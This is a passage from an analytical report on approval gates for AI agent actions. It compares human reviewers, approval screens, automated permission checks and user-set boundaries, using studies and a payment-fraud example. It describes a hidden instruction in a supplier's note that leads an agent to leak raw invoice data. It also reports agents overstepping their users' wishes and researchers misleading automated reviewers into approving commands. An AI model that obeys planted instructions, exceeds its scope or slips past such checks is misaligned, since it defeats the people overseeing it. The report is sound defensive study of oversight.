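| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in this simulation. Turan stresses that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way, and doesn't show that they do. The test set was also unusual, since its author labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous.

The model assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every error, which is too optimistic. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, and their miss rate later rose by only another 12 percentage points. If that pattern holds elsewhere, sending fewer requests will help, but most of the errors will remain.

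Field data show that approval habits change, but not how many approvals were wrong. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for code written by agents rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their review history. The code changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who weren't (70% against 43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted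 for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

Reviewers can also have good reason to check less closely when their queue is long. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute spent on one item delays every item behind it, so a reviewer with a long queue needs a stronger suspicion before examining an item closely.

### Disagreement about what counts as risky

When we use the error rate e, we assume that everyone agrees which actions are unsafe. People will agree that paying a forged invoice is unsafe, at least once the real supplier complains. Whether an agent may install a software package or tidy up someone's files is less clear.

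Turan gave the same 125 actions to three simulated reviewers, which were language models told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less.

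When a company eventually learns which decisions were right, as it does with most payment fraud, it can check reviewers' decisions against the results and keep whichever person or program makes fewer costly mistakes. In other cases, it has to state its own rules for what counts as a correct decision before anyone can count errors. Without those rules, one reviewer may approve a request that another would reject.

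### What the approval screen shows

An attentive reviewer may still lack the information needed to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for running a set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better screen helps. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine because the problem lies in an earlier step.

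Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Adds the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Adds the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
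| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the reviewer a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The screen linked this statement to the steps that supported it and did not label the action a violation.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the further gain from organising them is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People approved 7 of the 30 violations that depended on a link across several steps with either screen.

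Applied to the payment figures, these rates would make a reply worth about 279 euros with the first screen and 480 euros with the last. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas people get used to approving when almost every request is safe.

The consequence statement also has to be right. Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would produce it and found that the software detected 89.2% of violations. A reviewer who trusts the statement could easily approve the 10.8% that the software missed.

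### Does a deadline cause mistakes?

A deadline limits how long a genuine payment can wait, but it may also make the reviewer hurry, and experiments on fraud suggest that people judge less accurately under time pressure. In *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, the average d′, a measure of how well people told fraudulent material from legitimate material, was 1.70 with time pressure and 2.49 without it. A reviewer who makes both kinds of error equally often is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. That gives roughly 80% with time pressure and 89% without. In the payment example, the difference would cost about 144 euros per proposal. *Email fraud* also found fewer correct judgements under time pressure, but the effect was small.

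Professionals show a similar pattern. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* cites research on laboratory staff who check slides for abnormal cells. When the time per slide fell from 5 to 3.7 minutes, the rate of missed abnormalities rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are on average less likely to be valid.

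In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, participants relied more on the AI's advice when they were short of time, including when the advice was wrong. But time pressure lowered their overall performance less when they had the AI's help.

These studies limited the time for each decision, whereas a midnight deadline usually leaves hours. A reviewer who opens a request at 21:10 has 170 minutes for a six-minute check, but one who opens 20 requests at 23:30 has only 90 seconds for each. If the gate fails closed, the reviewer can check five properly and let the other 15 lapse, but may feel pressure to approve all 20 to avoid the late fees.

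Sending requests earlier would be a better remedy than dropping the deadline, because a late fee of 800 euros is much larger than the estimated 144 euros lost to hurried decisions. When too little time remains to check a new request, the company can also skip the reviewer and apply the default.

### Replacing the reviewer with an automated check

An automated check removes most of the response delay. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version of its check worked:

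1. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a check, as do actions that narrow user settings allow.

2. A language model quickly screens everything else and flags anything suspicious.

3. The model then reasons about each flagged action and either allows or blocks it. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval.

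The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a second agent reviews any action that would leave a sandbox. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative internal example, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the second agent reviewed the other 720. It refused seven. The first agent then found a safer way to continue in four cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three. A person reviewing all 720 actions at 33 seconds each would have needed more than six and a half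 hours.

OpenAI's reviewing agent caught 90.3% of constructed cases in which an agent overstepped its user's wishes. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

If a check caught 89% of forged invoices and wrongly blocked 0.4% of genuine ones, its answer would be worth about 693 euros in the payment example, compared with 93 euros for the inattentive reviewer's. But the 89% and 0.4% rates come from different tests, and the result depends heavily on the kind of mistake the check has to find.

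In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested the permission checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files. The checks approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the permitted scope and blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted ones. Of the 143 actions outside the scope, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old files might not say that colleagues' files are off limits.

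Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, and submitted the same actions again:

| | Original request | Request with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the scope that the checks approved | 67% to 92% | 8% to 26% |
| Permitted actions that the checks blocked | 10% to 42% | 2% to 3% |

In the payment example, all three checks would do worse than refusing every invoice with the first set of rates. With the second set, their answers would be worth roughly 550 to 700 euros. Using a stronger model without stating the scope didn't reliably help. Since the added sentences came from the test's answer key, ordinary users would probably write less complete ones.

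The command's text may also not be enough to judge what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a check that runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and then evaluates the effects. If it blocks the command, it restores the earlier state. With this check, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks on one benchmark, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems. The approach works for changes to local files but not for a bank payment, which nobody can try out first.

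An automated check alone doesn't guarantee that the agent can keep making progress. If the check wrongly blocks an action, the agent has to find another way to do the task, and sometimes there isn't one. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user and has to wait for replies again. If there is no user to ask, it stops.

Having a person review an action after the check adds less protection than it seems to if that person sees the check's verdict first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. To get an independent second opinion, a gate should record the reviewer's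 decision before showing the check's verdict.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The best argument for keeping a person on risky actions is that someone who sees a few important requests and has time to investigate them may judge them much better than a tester clicking through dozens. Anthropic's study doesn't measure how well such a reviewer performs, so it supports removing human approval from routine prompts more strongly than from a 40,000-euro payment.

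### Approving plans and boundaries

People can also approve a plan before the work starts, or a boundary such as "pay only accounts we have paid before, up to 5,000 euros". Actions within the boundary then don't have to wait for a reviewer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a report by Anthropic that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

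*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) draws on a classification in which deciding beforehand which actions are permitted counts as a form of oversight, but a gate that people pass as a matter of routine provides none.

Yang and colleagues' results support stating an agent's scope clearly. When they reran the 128 operations tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an action outside it in any of the 384 runs, so there were none for a reviewer to catch.

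However, people may not want to commit in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions of about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group had to allow or deny every action, a second decided only on the actions a model referred to them, and a third began by setting rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

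| Group | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed or denied every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| Decided what the model passed on | 53.9% | 10 |
| Set rules first | About 40% | 10.9 |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so most decisions came back to people as prompts. When a prompt showed an action that went beyond the task, people approved it two thirds of the time. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 and "allow" rules had permitted 15. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the actions beyond the task that they covered.

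People may have wanted some of the actions they approved. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but posed little danger. The model in the second group forwarded all seven actions, so the experiment doesn't show how well an automated check would have done alone.

A boundary therefore protects the company only where it settles the decision. "Never pay a new account without calling the supplier on a known number" settles it, but "ask about new accounts" returns the decision to a reviewer who may approve anything. The gate must also check every action against the boundary. If a person approves a plan to "settle this month's invoices" and the agent chooses the accounts, the approval is too vague to satisfy procedural safety, and the agent could use a forged account number and still follow the plan.
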